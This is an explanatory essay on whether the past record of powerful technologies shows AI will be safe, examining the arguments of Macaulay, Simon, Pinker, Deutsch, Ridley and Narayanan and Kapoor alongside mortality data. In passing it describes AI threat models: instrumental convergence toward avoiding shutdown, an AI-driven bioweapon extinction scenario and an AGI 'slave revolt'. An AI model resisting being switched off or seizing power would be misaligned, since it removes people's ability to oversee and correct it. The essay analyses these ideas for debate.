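# Does humanity's record of surviving powerful technologies show that AI will be safe?

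## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

Supporters of the track-record argument observe that earlier generations feared disaster from powerful inventions, yet people came to live longer and safer lives. Because artificial intelligence (AI) is another powerful invention, they infer that it will probably make life safer too. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist David Deutsch and the writer Matt Ridley are among the best-known defenders of this kind of optimism. Critics worry about a catastrophe, which here means an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and they doubt that a history without one is much evidence about AI.

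Both sides accept a good deal of the history and disagree mainly about what follows from it. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Past powerful technologies raised fears of disaster.
2. On balance, life became safer anyway.
3. AI is like those technologies in the respects that matter.
4. So AI will probably make life safer too.

Premise 1, that people feared past technologies and were wrong, gives a reason to discount present warnings. It fails if most of the inventions that did real damage arrived without any alarm. It is also weaker if the old fears concerned different harms, since a national bankruptcy that never came is weak evidence against human extinction. The argument doesn't depend entirely on this premise, because technology could have a good record even if nobody had ever worried about it. But without the premise, the argument would lose its reason for discounting the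 people who worry now.

Premise 2, that life became safer, could be false even if every past prediction of doom was wrong, because technologies also cause harms that nobody predicted. Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) gives the example of automobile air bags. Before the bags came into mass use around 1990, safety engineers crash-tested them with dummies of many body weights, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, until engineers studied real accidents and improved the design. "Safer" is also ambiguous, because death rates can fall while the worst possible outcome gets worse. After 1945, people in rich countries could expect to live longer than their grandparents had, but they also lived within reach of nuclear weapons.

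Someone can accept all of that history and still reject premise 3, that AI is relevantly similar. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, that using the past in this way "stands on shaky ground", citing the exponential and unpredictable pace of AI progress. That is a real difference, but every invention differs from its predecessors somehow, so the objection works only if pace affected how the earlier cases turned out. If societies stayed safe by correcting their mistakes, a technology that advances faster than they can correct them is relevantly different, but speed may matter much less if they stayed safe for some other reason.

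Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only that AI will probably make life safer. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will make life safer still assigns a 10% chance to other outcomes, and catastrophe could account for much of that 10%.

### Macaulay and Simon

The argument is much older than AI. In 1830 the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay reviewed a book by the poet Robert Southey, who thought the English had been better off just before the Reformation than at any time before or since. Macaulay cited death records to argue that the English had been living longer for generations, and he found it incredible that people could live longer while their bodily condition got worse. He then listed nearly a century and a half of alarm about taxes and the national debt, from the patriots of 1640 to the statesmen of 1783, who all expected ruin from sums the country later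 carried easily.

In his best-known sentence, which follows that list in *Southey*, Macaulay asked on what principle people who "see nothing but improvement behind us" must "expect nothing but deterioration before us". In *The Rational Optimist* (2010), Ridley quotes from the same passage and adds that pessimists in every generation since have believed they stood at a turning point. The extract appears in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020).

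Macaulay's wording is more careful than its later use suggests. He was challenging a man who expected *nothing but* decline, and one can refute that view without showing that the future is safe. A few lines earlier in the review, which Econlib publishes in full, he concedes that he cannot absolutely prove the pessimists wrong. He also says he knew of no people that had clearly gone backwards "except from the influence of violent and terrible calamities", such as those that ruined the Roman empire or desolated Italy in the early sixteenth century. That exception was minor in his account of wages, bread and medicine, but it covers most of what a debate about catastrophe is about. He attributed the record to the industry of individuals, which "creates faster than governments can squander, and repairs whatever invaders can destroy", but that explanation assumes that people survive to make the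 repairs.

The American economist Julian Simon gave the argument its modern form in his work on natural resources. Many writers of the 1970s expected growing populations to run short of metals, food and fuel. Simon replied that copper had been getting cheaper relative to wages since 1800, and he treated that price as the proper measure of scarcity. In the conclusion to *The Ultimate Resource*, he explains why he thought this happened. As population and income grow, people use more of a resource and its price rises. The higher price leads inventors and entrepreneurs to look for new supplies or substitutes. Many fail, at their own expense, but some succeed, and prices end up lower than before the shortage began.

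Simon also explained when to trust a trend. In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, the opening chapter of the same book, he tells the forecaster to ask whether there is any convincing reason to think the coming period will differ from the past, and then whether there is a reasonable explanation for the trend. If nothing suggests a break and the explanation is solid, the forecaster should project the trend forward. He also allows the projection without a solid theory if the data are overwhelming. The procedure requires that past and future belong to "the same statistical universe", so that earlier conditions continue to hold.

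Simon's own example shows why that condition matters. A restaurant chain that wants to know the cost of one more hamburger shop can average the costs of the shops it has just built. A firm facing a type of project it has never attempted has to analyse the design piece by piece, which Simon considered much less reliable than using a record and worth doing only when no record exists. A critic will say that nobody has direct experience of machines more capable than people, so by Simon's rule we should study the design of AI. An optimist will answer that the relevant experience is with new technology in general, and that we have a great deal of it. Simon's text does not settle this. He warned readers against thinking their own age different from all earlier ones, but in the next paragraph he said that his own age was fundamentally different, because life expectancy can go from 25 to 75 only once.

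### Counting cases and explaining them

Macaulay and Simon each counted past cases and offered a cause for them, two steps that are easy to confuse. The counting is enumerative induction, the inference that the next case will be like past ones because there have been many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the basic form: all the Fs observed so far have been G, the next thing is an F, and therefore the next thing will be G. In the track-record argument, F is "powerful technology" and G is "left life safer".

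Mechanism-based induction infers that the next case will be like past ones because whatever caused the past outcomes is still at work. Someone who has cracked five good eggs from a box and expects the sixth to be good is only counting. In *Scientific inference* (2016), the philosopher Samir Okasha adds to this example that all the eggs carry the same best-before date. The prediction can then rest on a cause, freshness, that the sixth egg shares with the other five. Knowing the cause also makes it clear what would weaken the prediction. If the sixth egg came from another farm and had no date on it, the count of five good eggs would be the same, but most of the reason for trusting the sixth would be gone.

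(Neither kind of reasoning is deductive, so in both the premises can be true and the conclusion false. Whether anything justifies induction at all is David Hume's old problem, and it applies to eggs as much as to AI.)

Explaining a record takes more work than counting past survivals, because it requires finding the cause. In Okasha's example, cheese vanishes from a larder, leaving a few crumbs, after a night of scratching noises. A mouse is the best explanation, though a maid who stole the cheese and an overheating boiler that made the noises would also fit the facts. Similarly, lifespans and the power of machines have risen together, and the machines may be the cause. But rising wealth could have paid for the machines and, separately, for sewers, doctors and safety inspectors. An optimist who argues from a mechanism has to identify which of these protected people and then show that it will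 protect them from AI. Those who only count past survivals don't have to do this, but they have no answer when a critic points to a difference between AI and earlier technologies.

Deciding what to count is itself difficult. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred within a group of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose one Englishwoman in ten lives to 90, a figure Okasha uses as an illustration. If we know nothing else about an Englishwoman, 10% is a sensible estimate of her chance of reaching that age. But if she smokes, and her mother and grandmother both lived to 100, she belongs to several groups with different base rates, and the rates alone don't show which group to use. Similarly, AI belongs both to the class of inventions that frightened people and to the much smaller class of inventions that could kill millions of people.

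The word "probability" has two meanings in this argument. A base rate is a frequency, or how often something happens. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe is a degree of belief based on the evidence, since there is no series of past AI transitions from which to count a frequency. It is legitimate to base a degree of belief on a frequency, as people do when they buy insurance, but only to the extent that the reference class is a good one.

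To judge the argument, we also need to distinguish realised harm from expected harm. Realised harm is the harm that happened. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the possibilities, whether or not any of them occurs. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has caused no realised harm. But if the trip had a one in a thousand chance of killing somebody, its expected harm was a thousandth of a death, and a thousand such trips would kill about one person. His safe arrival does not show that the drive was safe. According to Hansson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, expected harm is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, while other specialists use the word for the probability alone. Two experts can therefore give different answers about the same danger while agreeing on the facts.

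Annual probability is the chance that an event happens in a given year. Even a small annual probability adds up over time. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰) and a 63% chance in a century. This calculation assumes that the annual chance stays the same and that whether it floods one year does not affect the chance of a flood the next. If somebody builds or removes a dam upstream, the 1% figure no longer applies.

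### More good than harm, and low risk

The conclusion that AI will "make life safer" covers both the claim that AI will do more good than harm on average and the claim that it carries a low risk of catastrophe. People often treat these claims as one. Both could be true, but the first does not imply the second.

An invented example shows how AI could do more good than harm on average and still be dangerous. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of giving everyone alive 20 extra years of life, perhaps through better medicine, and a 5% chance of killing everyone, with each person losing 40 remaining years. The expected gain is 0.95 × 20, or 19 years per person, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 40, or 2 years. Each person gains 17 years on average, yet a 5% chance of killing everyone is not low. The average stays positive until the chance of catastrophe reaches one in three. If the benefit were 200 extra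 years, it would stay positive until that chance reached about 83%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues along these lines in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. His models suggest that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". This case for going ahead doesn't require the danger to be small, but it does depend on whose interests are counted. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and in the version he posted to an online forum he cautions that other important factors would affect the best timing all things considered. If the loss in the invented example also included 1,000 years of life in later generations for every person now living, the same 5% would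 mean an expected loss of 52 years against a gain of 19, unless AI also greatly benefited those generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who takes seriously the possibility that he himself will die in an AI catastrophe, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

A technology can also be dangerous without threatening humanity's survival. Cigarette smokers, for example, have about a 50% chance of having their lives shortened by smoking-related disease, according to the estimate in Hansson's article.

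Simon distinguished between improving trends and the risk of catastrophe. In a 1995 essay for the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, he wrote that his good news concerned broad aggregate measures, such as life expectancy rather than AIDS. He expected those trends to continue indefinitely, but he also allowed that irrational war "or some new pollution may finish us off", without attaching a probability to it.

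## What Pinker, Deutsch, Ridley and others argue

The best-known technological optimists rarely make the four-step argument in its plain form. They all cite the record of progress, but each also tries to explain it, and much of what they say about AI doesn't rely on that record. They also disagree about what AI is. Pinker wants it to be a tool, Deutsch expects its most advanced form to be a person, Ridley compares it to a crowd of competing species, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it to electricity.

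### Pinker on progress and doom

Much of Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) presents data showing that people live longer, healthier and safer lives than their ancestors did. Pinker adapted one chapter, on whether a catastrophe could end this progress, into an essay for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. The essay relies less on these trends than one might expect. Pinker takes them as given, asks about the threats that "lurk behind" them, and grants that nobody can promise a cataclysm will never happen.

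His boldest claim, based on natural hazards, is that technology has made our era "a uniquely safe one". An asteroid, a supervolcano or a burst of gamma rays could have wiped out our ancestors at any time, and they could have done nothing about it. We can track asteroids and could nudge a dangerous one off course. NASA has worked out how to draw enough heat from a supervolcano to stop it erupting. The claim therefore rests on what technology lets people do, not on how many dangers they have survived.

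But it leaves out the dangers that technology creates. Pinker mentions that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of roughly one in a million per year, or one in 10,000 per century. Removing every natural hazard would lower the chance of extinction this century by only about 0.01 percentage points. If nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI together add more than that, technology has made extinction more likely on balance. Pinker wrote that the era is uniquely safe "in that sense". His point about asteroids is sound, but readers who drop the qualification take it as a much larger claim.

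Pinker takes some human-made dangers more seriously than others. He considers some imaginary, including extinction by AI and the Y2K bug, which was supposed to cripple computers on 1 January 2000. He finds mass starvation and resource exhaustion less fanciful, but argues that better farming, smaller families and the price mechanism Simon described are already reducing them. He considers climate change and nuclear war real and far from solved.

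Pinker does appeal to the record when he discusses these last two. Governments dealt with atmospheric nuclear testing and the ozone hole. The world survived Stalin and Mao, whom he calls half-mad despots with nuclear weapons, and it has since cut nuclear arsenals by 85%. It has also cut the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of GDP by 44%, though total emissions can rise while that ratio falls. He concludes from this that solving the remaining problems is "by no means utopian". A few successes are good evidence that such problems can be solved, but they don't show that people will probably solve them, and the essay gives no other argument that they will.

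Pinker is suspicious of anyone who puts a number on such dangers. We can't replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, he writes, so a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 mostly reflects how confident the assessor feels. Statistics on past wars don't help him much either, because the largest wars are too few and too scattered to fit a reliable curve. These doubts apply to reassuring estimates as well as alarming ones. He describes the exotic threats as having "minuscule or unknown probabilities", but if a probability is unknown, we can't say that it is minuscule.

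Much of the essay is about the harm false alarms do, which is unrelated to the record of technology. Fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, he argues, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion. Alarm can also lead to fatalism. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of the respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people must therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love. These are stronger reasons to check a warning before spreading it than to ignore it, because silence about a real danger also does harm.

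### Romer's two kinds of optimism

Pinker says his position is the opposite of complacency, and in *Enlightenment Now* he explains it with a distinction from the economist Paul Romer. In *Conditional Optimism*, Romer compares complacent optimists to a child who expects presents to arrive, and conditional optimists to a child who wants a treehouse and thinks she can have one if she finds the materials and persuades her friends to help.

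Romer developed the idea while discussing resource prices, the same kind of evidence that Simon used. Over two centuries, annual resource extraction grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000, yet prices showed no long-run tendency to rise. Simon would project that trend forward, whereas Romer asks why progress seems effortless. He answers that people produce it in response to incentives, and that even small incentives produce a lot of it.

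Incentives can also reward harmful inventions. The market price of fossil fuel includes no charge for greenhouse gases, so inventors have kept finding cheaper ways to extract fuel that the world would be better off leaving in the ground. Romer thinks the world has far too much fossil fuel, the opposite of the resource shortage that the Club of Rome predicted in the 1970s. He recommends a tax on emissions that starts very low and rises on a schedule everyone knows in advance, so that inventors start work early on ways to avoid paying it.

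Romer's example makes the record harder to judge, because cheap fuel did not run out but burning it harmed the climate. If life became safer because people worked to make it safer, the record is no reason to think they can stop. Many who worry about AI would agree. The philosopher Émile Torres, who attacked Pinker's chapter on existential threats in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter*, also endorses conditional optimism. The two sides disagree about how large the dangers are and how much work they require.

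### Pinker on AI

Pinker's argument that AI will not exterminate us relies mainly on claims about intelligence. In the *Globe and Mail* essay, he says that evolution gave humans both intelligence and a desire to dominate, but that a designed intelligence need not have that desire. He repeated the point in 2022 in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, mocking the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers replied that he had missed instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Such an AI could come into conflict with people without any desire to rule them.

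Pinker has a separate answer to the fear that an AI would cause havoc while single-mindedly pursuing some harmless goal. He says this would require designers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding what people meant. But a machine could understand what people meant and still not act on it. In a 2023 conversation with Deutsch, published by the podcaster Joseph Walker as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker himself cited Hume for the view that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. If so, high intelligence guarantees neither good goals nor bad ones.

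His point about testing draws more on past technology than the rest of his argument does. He told Walker that brakes and a steering wheel are not optional safety equipment, because a car is meant to go where the driver wants, and that a bicycle tyre that blows out is simply a bad tyre. For the same reason, he thinks every AI researcher should be a safety researcher. This is mechanism-based induction: engineers made earlier machines reasonably safe because a dangerous product fails at its purpose, and AI developers have the same motive.

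Walker objected that the danger comes from the most careless developer, and that a race rewards whoever cuts corners. Pinker answered that sophisticated systems take large networks of people to build, who work under the ordinary constraints of companies and other institutions. He was less confident about malicious users. Asked in effect whether defenders would outsmart somebody who used AI to engineer a virus, he said we don't know.

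He also said that many of AI's harms, like those of other technologies, will probably become apparent only after engineers have built particular systems. Engineers improved air bags by learning from such harms. This method works well as long as the early failures are small enough to learn from, but people who expect an AI catastrophe doubt that they will be. Pinker does not think every technology has turned out well. He said the world would be better off without nuclear weapons, and he could imagine halting gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities such as spreading more easily.

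Earlier in 2023 Pinker had discussed AI by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who had argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker complained that people who fear extinction build long chains of reasoning out of one dubious assumption after another. The arithmetic supports him when every step is necessary. Five steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, have only about a 33% chance of all being true. But if disaster could happen in several separate ways, their probabilities add up, and a doubtful step in one of them lowers the total only a little.

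Pinker's most recent statement is *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay published on 23 November. That autumn, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker refused because he considers competitive debates a poor way to seek the truth. The essay opens with AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025. In one version, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker openly disbelieves both the story and Alexander's estimate that the chance of extinction by AI is between one in five and one in three. He also points out that 2027 was only six weeks away. But 2027 was the year the scenario's authors considered most likely when they published it, and their median estimates were somewhat later, so an uneventful 2027 would be only modest evidence against their forecast.

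### Deutsch on knowledge

Pinker opens *Enlightenment Now* with an epigraph from Deutsch, who claims that people can solve any problem, given the right knowledge, unless the solution would violate the laws of nature. *The Bright Side* includes Deutsch's argument for this, in a text from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He reasons that a sick person is a physical object. If the laws of physics allow that object to become the same person in good health, a cure is possible, and only the knowledge of how to bring it about is missing. He applies the same reasoning to every evil that physics doesn't make unavoidable and concludes that all such evils come from insufficient knowledge.

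Deutsch calls this principle optimism, but he describes it as a way of explaining failure, "not prophesying success". He argues that when people try to improve things and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time". The words "in time" matter a great deal for catastrophe, because a possible cure does not help a patient who dies before anyone discovers it, and a species cannot recover from extinction.

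Deutsch illustrates this attitude with a prisoner who delays his execution for a year by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that time the king might die, the prisoner might escape, or he might learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk. Deutsch says the prisoner can't know today what he will think of tomorrow, so he shouldn't plan as if no good idea will ever come. This is sensible advice, but Deutsch doesn't intend it as an estimate of the prisoner's chances, and it doesn't provide one.

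Deutsch also separates the principle from his personal expectations. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told the science journalist John Horgan that he is also optimistic in the sense that he expects progress to continue. When asked what worried him most, he named weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. In the conversation with Pinker, he said that we will eventually have to spread the Enlightenment to such people, "otherwise we're doomed".

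Deutsch cannot be making the track-record argument, because he rejects induction. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses. Past observations can expose a bad explanation, but accumulating more of them doesn't support a prediction. He likes Bertrand Russell's story of the chicken that trusts the farmer until he wrings its neck. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating, the practice of adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in, can help people choose among existing explanations but can't generate new ones.

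For similar reasons, Deutsch refuses to state a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will destroy humanity. He told Walker that anyone who answers zero or one is claiming that no evidence could change their mind. If someone answers one in a million, others will reply that even this is too high a risk of ending civilisation, and that we must do anything to prevent it. (That last step follows only if extinction is infinitely bad. If the loss is finite, a one-in-a-million chance of it justifies only limited precautions.) Pinker was more willing to start from base rates. He pointed out that successful forecasters of terrorism begin with the number of attacks in recent years, then adjust it as they learn more. Deutsch wants an explanation before he will extrapolate anything.

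Deutsch's history also gives little support for predicting survival by counting past cases. He guesses that there were earlier "mini-enlightenments", brief periods when people welcomed criticism and made rapid progress, and that all of them except, so far, our own soon ended. Generalizing from those cases would predict that ours will end too. Deutsch bases his optimism on an explanation instead. We have what Popper called traditions of criticism, customs and institutions that let people find and correct mistakes, and Deutsch thinks these traditions have no built-in limit. His principle leaves open whether they can correct a mistake before it becomes irreversible.

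### Deutsch on machines as people

Deutsch distinguishes AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do. He regards ordinary AI as one more technology and compares its safety to that of driverless cars, where politicians decide how many deaths are acceptable and engineers then meet that standard. But he thinks an AGI would be a person. It would choose its own goals, and nobody could specify in advance what it should do, so he compares creating one to raising a child.

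AGIs could then be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". Deutsch thinks people who belong to an open society have no inherent tendency to violence, and that we will avoid a robot apocalypse by giving AGIs full rights and membership of the culture. He considers forcing them to compute for us slavery, and the most likely disaster he can see is a slave revolt. Pinker disagreed. He saw no reason for a machine to want freedom unless someone programmed it to, and he preferred to build AIs "as tools rather than as agents or rivals".

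Deutsch therefore accepts the likeness to earlier technologies (premise 3) for ordinary AI but denies it for AGI, which he called a wholly different type of technology. For AGI he uses another reference class, human children, and here he does give a rough frequency, saying that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. Anyone who applies that rate to AGIs has to assume that they would respond to upbringing as children do and that a bad AGI could do no more damage than a bad human.

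Deutsch supports the latter assumption by arguing that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other. Human brains can therefore think whatever an AGI can think, he says, apart from differences in speed and memory that technology can even out. But technology might do so too late, because an AGI that thought a thousand times faster than its makers could do a great deal before they caught up. In 2023, Deutsch did not consider the matter urgent. He saw no sign that AGI was coming soon and compared research on its safety to research on the safety of starships.

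### Ridley on exchange and competition

Ridley's case in *The Rational Optimist* is closer to Simon's. He argued that living standards rise because people trade, specialise and combine one another's ideas, a process he called "ideas having sex". In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), he said that about half the world lived in extreme poverty when he was born and about 9% does today, and that farmers produce about one and a half times as many calories per person as in 1960, for twice as many people, on almost the same amount of land. He credits exchange for these gains and thinks it will bring more wherever governments allow it.

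Ridley is also a conditional optimist, but he worries that people will block innovation, whereas Romer wants governments to steer it with a tax. Ridley told the Hoover Institution that his optimism about what we could achieve by 2050 is matched by a growing pessimism about how much of it we will prevent, mainly through bad policy, excessive regulation and hostility to anything new. He was also "spooked" by chatbots' tendency to make things up. If later systems learn from those inventions, the errors could compound into what he called a technology death spiral. He considered this possible but doubted it would happen.

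He also admitted that he had been "too starry eyed" about social media. He had expected it to help people understand one another's views, but now thinks it has made politics more polarised. He recalled that people were just as utopian about radio before dictators used it for propaganda. Histories of technological alarm tend to collect failed predictions of disaster, but the record should also include hopes that came to nothing.

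The Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley: We're using the wrong pronouns for AI* reports a new argument that Ridley made at a London conference in 2026. He said people are wrong to imagine a single superintelligence: "It's not it. It's them." He expects an ecosystem of many kinds of AI, each in its own niche and held in check by its rivals. Viruses and great white sharks would kill us, he said, but none of them takes over because everything else is competing for the same resources. Stephen McBride's *New Podcast* quotes Ridley's practical version of the argument, which is to "use an AI to catch an AI."

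Here, as in *The Rational Optimist*, Ridley credits order to competition that nobody planned, but his evidence is different. Trade made people richer because both sides gained from it, and sharks and viruses don't trade. The new argument relies instead on rivals in nature preventing any one species from winning, and humans are an exception to that. Pinker said in an interview about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast that human reason is how our species came to occupy every niche on the planet and drive other animals to extinction. Competition among people did not protect those animals. Likewise, a balance of power among AIs might keep any one of them from dominating the others and still be bad for us, unless some of the strongest were reliably on our side.

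The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from history. He compares a world with one supremely powerful AI, built by trustworthy people, to a world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AIs. He argues that plural societies have proved more resilient and done more for their people, so we should prefer the second world unless somebody produces extremely strong evidence that AI is different. He expects accidents and malicious use, as with every technology from the printing press to mobile phones. Of these writers, Naam comes closest to the plain track-record argument, and he explicitly states the burden of proof that usually goes with it. But he mainly uses history to compare free societies with centralised ones, which could justify choosing many AIs over one without showing that either choice is safe.

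### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with living things. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they criticised both utopians and pessimists for treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They proposed to think of it as "normal", like electricity and the internet. The label is less dismissive than it sounds, since electricity transformed almost everything. A few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

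Their main claim is that an invention changes society only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it, and that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. They cite earlier technologies as evidence of how long such changes take. The argument doesn't require those technologies to have done more good than harm, so someone who rejects the second premise of the track-record argument could still accept it. If the argument is right, society will have time to adapt to AI, but it may not use that time well.

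Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. They object both to people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and to people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. In medicine, their example, some technologists expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics that trials are slow, and ask how to make them faster.

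The same delays may slow harm less than they slow benefits. A hospital waits for a trial before it uses a new drug, but a criminal who uses AI to attack the hospital's computers needs no regulator's approval. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a range of defences rather than relying on keeping models from people who would misuse them or on training every model to behave well. They consider resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and failures, the most neglected of these defences.

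Their argument could also fail if AI automates AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. An AI company can use its own models without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to change, so the usual delays might not apply. The three researchers take this possibility seriously and have begun to test for it. They report that AI is improving rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that its performance on open-ended work is falling further behind. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is sensible because the result could change much faster than the history of electricity would suggest.

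### The positions compared

These writers agree about history but favor different policies. Pinker wants AIs to remain tools, while Deutsch believes treating an AGI as a tool would give it a good reason to rebel. Ridley fears that regulation will stifle innovation, and Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform so they can keep doing their job.

| | Main premise | Use of the record | Conclusion about AI | Advice |
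|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | People can solve problems, and engineers build machines to serve human needs | Evidence that hard global problems are solvable | Extinction is far-fetched, but ordinary harms and misuse are real | Build AI as tools, correct harms as they appear, and give priority to climate change and nuclear war |
| Deutsch | Avoidable evils come from insufficient knowledge | Refuses to extrapolate from it | AI is a technology; AGIs will be people and as dangerous as people | Protect criticism, and give AGIs rights in an open society |
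| Ridley | Exchange and competition produce benefits that nobody planned | Evidence that exchange raises living standards | Rival AIs will stop any one of them from taking over | Trade freely, regulate lightly, and use AIs to police AIs |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People and organisations are slow to change | Evidence of how long new technologies take to spread | AI will transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations largely set | Reform institutions, build resilience, and test for self-improving AI |

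## Which harms are counted in the record

The second premise of the track-record argument is that life became safer "on balance". Whether this is true depends on which harms we weigh against the deaths avoided and how we measure those harms.

### The case that life became safer

If we count only deaths, the case is very strong. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (2025), from the Global Burden of Disease study of 204 countries and territories, estimates that female life expectancy rose from 51.2 years in 1950 to 76.3 in 2023. Covid-19 reduced it to 74.7 in 2021, but it had returned to its 2019 level by 2023. UNICEF's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) reports that the death rate of children under five has fallen by about 60% since 1990, although 4.9 million of them still died in 2024. This decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015, according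 to the World Health Organization's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026).

Famines and natural disasters also kill far fewer people than they used to, and driving a given distance has become much less deadly:

| | Earlier | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Famine deaths per year, worldwide | 1.3 million (1870–1970) | about 170,000 (1970–2022) |
| Natural disaster deaths per year, worldwide | 524,000 (1920s) | 13,000 (early 2020s) |
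| Road deaths per 100 million miles driven, United States | 24 (1921) | 1.3 (2023) |

The famine averages come from totals in the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers famines that killed more than 100,000 people. *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century* (Gresser, 2023) gives the disaster figures, and the road figures are official US statistics. The latest disaster figure is an average over only a few years, so one event can change it a lot. The earthquake that struck Turkey and Syria in February 2023, for example, killed more than 50,000 people. But world population has quadrupled since the 1920s, so even a much worse decade would leave the death rate far below its old level.

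Technology deserves some of the credit for the decline in famine deaths, but we can't tell how much from the death totals. Similar weather caused two famines in northern China, according to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013), but the one in the 1870s killed between 9 and 13 million people and the one in the 1920s killed about half a million. Better transport, which let relief arrive quickly, was an important reason for the difference. Yet China's worst famine came later, between 1959 and 1961, when the policies of the Great Leap Forward led to about 30 million deaths. Our World in Data attributes the decline in famine deaths since then partly to higher crop yields, trade and medicine, and partly to the spread of democracy and a decline in war.

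### Deaths that technology causes

Technology also kills people. The WHO attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco, about 4.2 million to outdoor air pollution and 1.19 million to road traffic. Together these come to about a fifth of the 60.1 million deaths in 2023. The true share is smaller, because the tobacco and air pollution estimates can count the same death and because some outdoor pollution comes from desert dust and wildfires. Smoke from cooking fires and simple stoves kills roughly 3 million more people a year, but those deaths are hard to blame on modern technology, since electric and gas stoves help prevent them.

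Mortality tables leave out much of the damage that leaded petrol did. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, and the United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. But lead also harms children's brains. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that exposure from leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

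These harms raise a problem for enumerative induction, which needs many past cases, even though they don't show that technology as a whole made life more dangerous. If each technology is a separate case, the record is mixed, because cigarettes and leaded petrol are clear failures. Treating technology as a whole as the case gives a good outcome, but leaves only one case to generalize from. The benefits of vaccines can outweigh the harms of cigarettes without making the next invention any less likely to resemble cigarettes.

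An optimist can answer that AI is more like many inventions than a single product, so the combined record of past technologies is the right comparison. That is plausible for AI's ordinary uses, since medical software can fail while driving software succeeds. It is less plausible if the same few models run everywhere, because a single flaw could then affect all of those uses at once.

### Totals and rates

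The GBD collaborators found that annual deaths rose by 35.2% between 1950 and 2023, while the age-standardised death rate fell by 66.6%. An age-standardised rate compares populations as if they had the same mix of ages, so a country doesn't look unhealthy merely because its people live to old age. The rate is the better measure here because everyone dies, so a larger population eventually has more deaths however safe its members are.

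The choice is harder for American roads. Deaths per mile fell by about 95% between 1921 and 2023, but Americans drove so much more that annual deaths rose from about 13,000 to about 41,000. Deaths per head hardly changed: about 12 in every 100,000 Americans died on the roads in each of those years. Someone deciding whether to make a particular trip should look at the rate per mile, by which driving became roughly twenty times safer. But for someone asking whether cars are a smaller danger to the average American than they were a century ago, the answer is no. (The extra miles were presumably worth something to the people who drove them.)

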